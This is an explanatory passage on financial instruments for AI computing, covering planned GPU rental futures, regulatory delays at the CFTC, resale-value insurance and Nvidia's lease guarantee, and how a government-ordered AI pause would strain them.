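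A hedge is a contract that pays out when its owner loses money elsewhere. CME Group (2026), which runs one of the world's largest futures exchanges, planned to launch two for AI computing on October 5. One would track the hourly rent of an Nvidia H100 and the other that of a B200, and each contract would represent a month's rent. At September's rate, a chip owner who sold an H100 contract would lock in about $2,400 for the month. If a pause then cut rents by 47 percent, the contract would pay the owner about $1,100, enough to replace the lost rent. The money would come from the buyer, which might be a lab that wanted protection from rising rents. Such a lab would lose money on its hedge just as the pause hurt its business.

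These futures weren't trading at the end of October. The CFTC, the American futures regulator, worried in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) that computing might not yet be standardized or traded widely enough, and that dominant companies might be able to manipulate prices. According to Campbell's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, CME could not get approval in time for its planned launch. Srinivasan (2026) reports in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the regulator received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing their contracts on October 29.

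Smaller markets already exist. Ornn operates under an exemption for small firms, according to Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026), and the trading firm FalconX has arranged a private swap based on Ornn's H100 price index. But contracts based on rental prices may not protect a lender who has to sell a repossessed chip. Barkr (2026), a company that values chips for lenders, found that resale prices and rents have not moved together.

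Insurance against low resale prices is also available. Since March 2026, some chip loans have come with a guarantee, backed by the insurer Munich Re, that pays the difference if a chip seized after a default sells for less than predicted (Musselwhite, 2026, *USD.AI & Barker launch insured GPU loan coverage backed by Munich Re*). Coverager's *Matcha Holdings* lists a San Francisco startup whose policy guarantees a minimum resale price for servers.

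Nvidia has made a much larger promise, guaranteeing that chips leased under its $500 billion financing plan will keep at least 25 percent of their original value during the lease, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*. The guarantee on the $67,000 chip is $16,750, so a lender owed $39,000 after one year could still lose about $22,000 if the tenant defaulted in a pause. If the whole $500 billion went into chips that became worthless, Nvidia would owe $125 billion, about two recent quarters of profit, at a time when its orders had collapsed.

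Insurers usually rely on their customers' losses happening at different times, but a pause would hit every chip owner on the same day. An insurer could respond by charging high premiums, limiting its total payout or excluding losses caused by government orders. That exclusion would leave an owner with no cover for a pause. Insurance without it would give owners less reason to lobby against a pause, but their insurers would have a new reason to do so.
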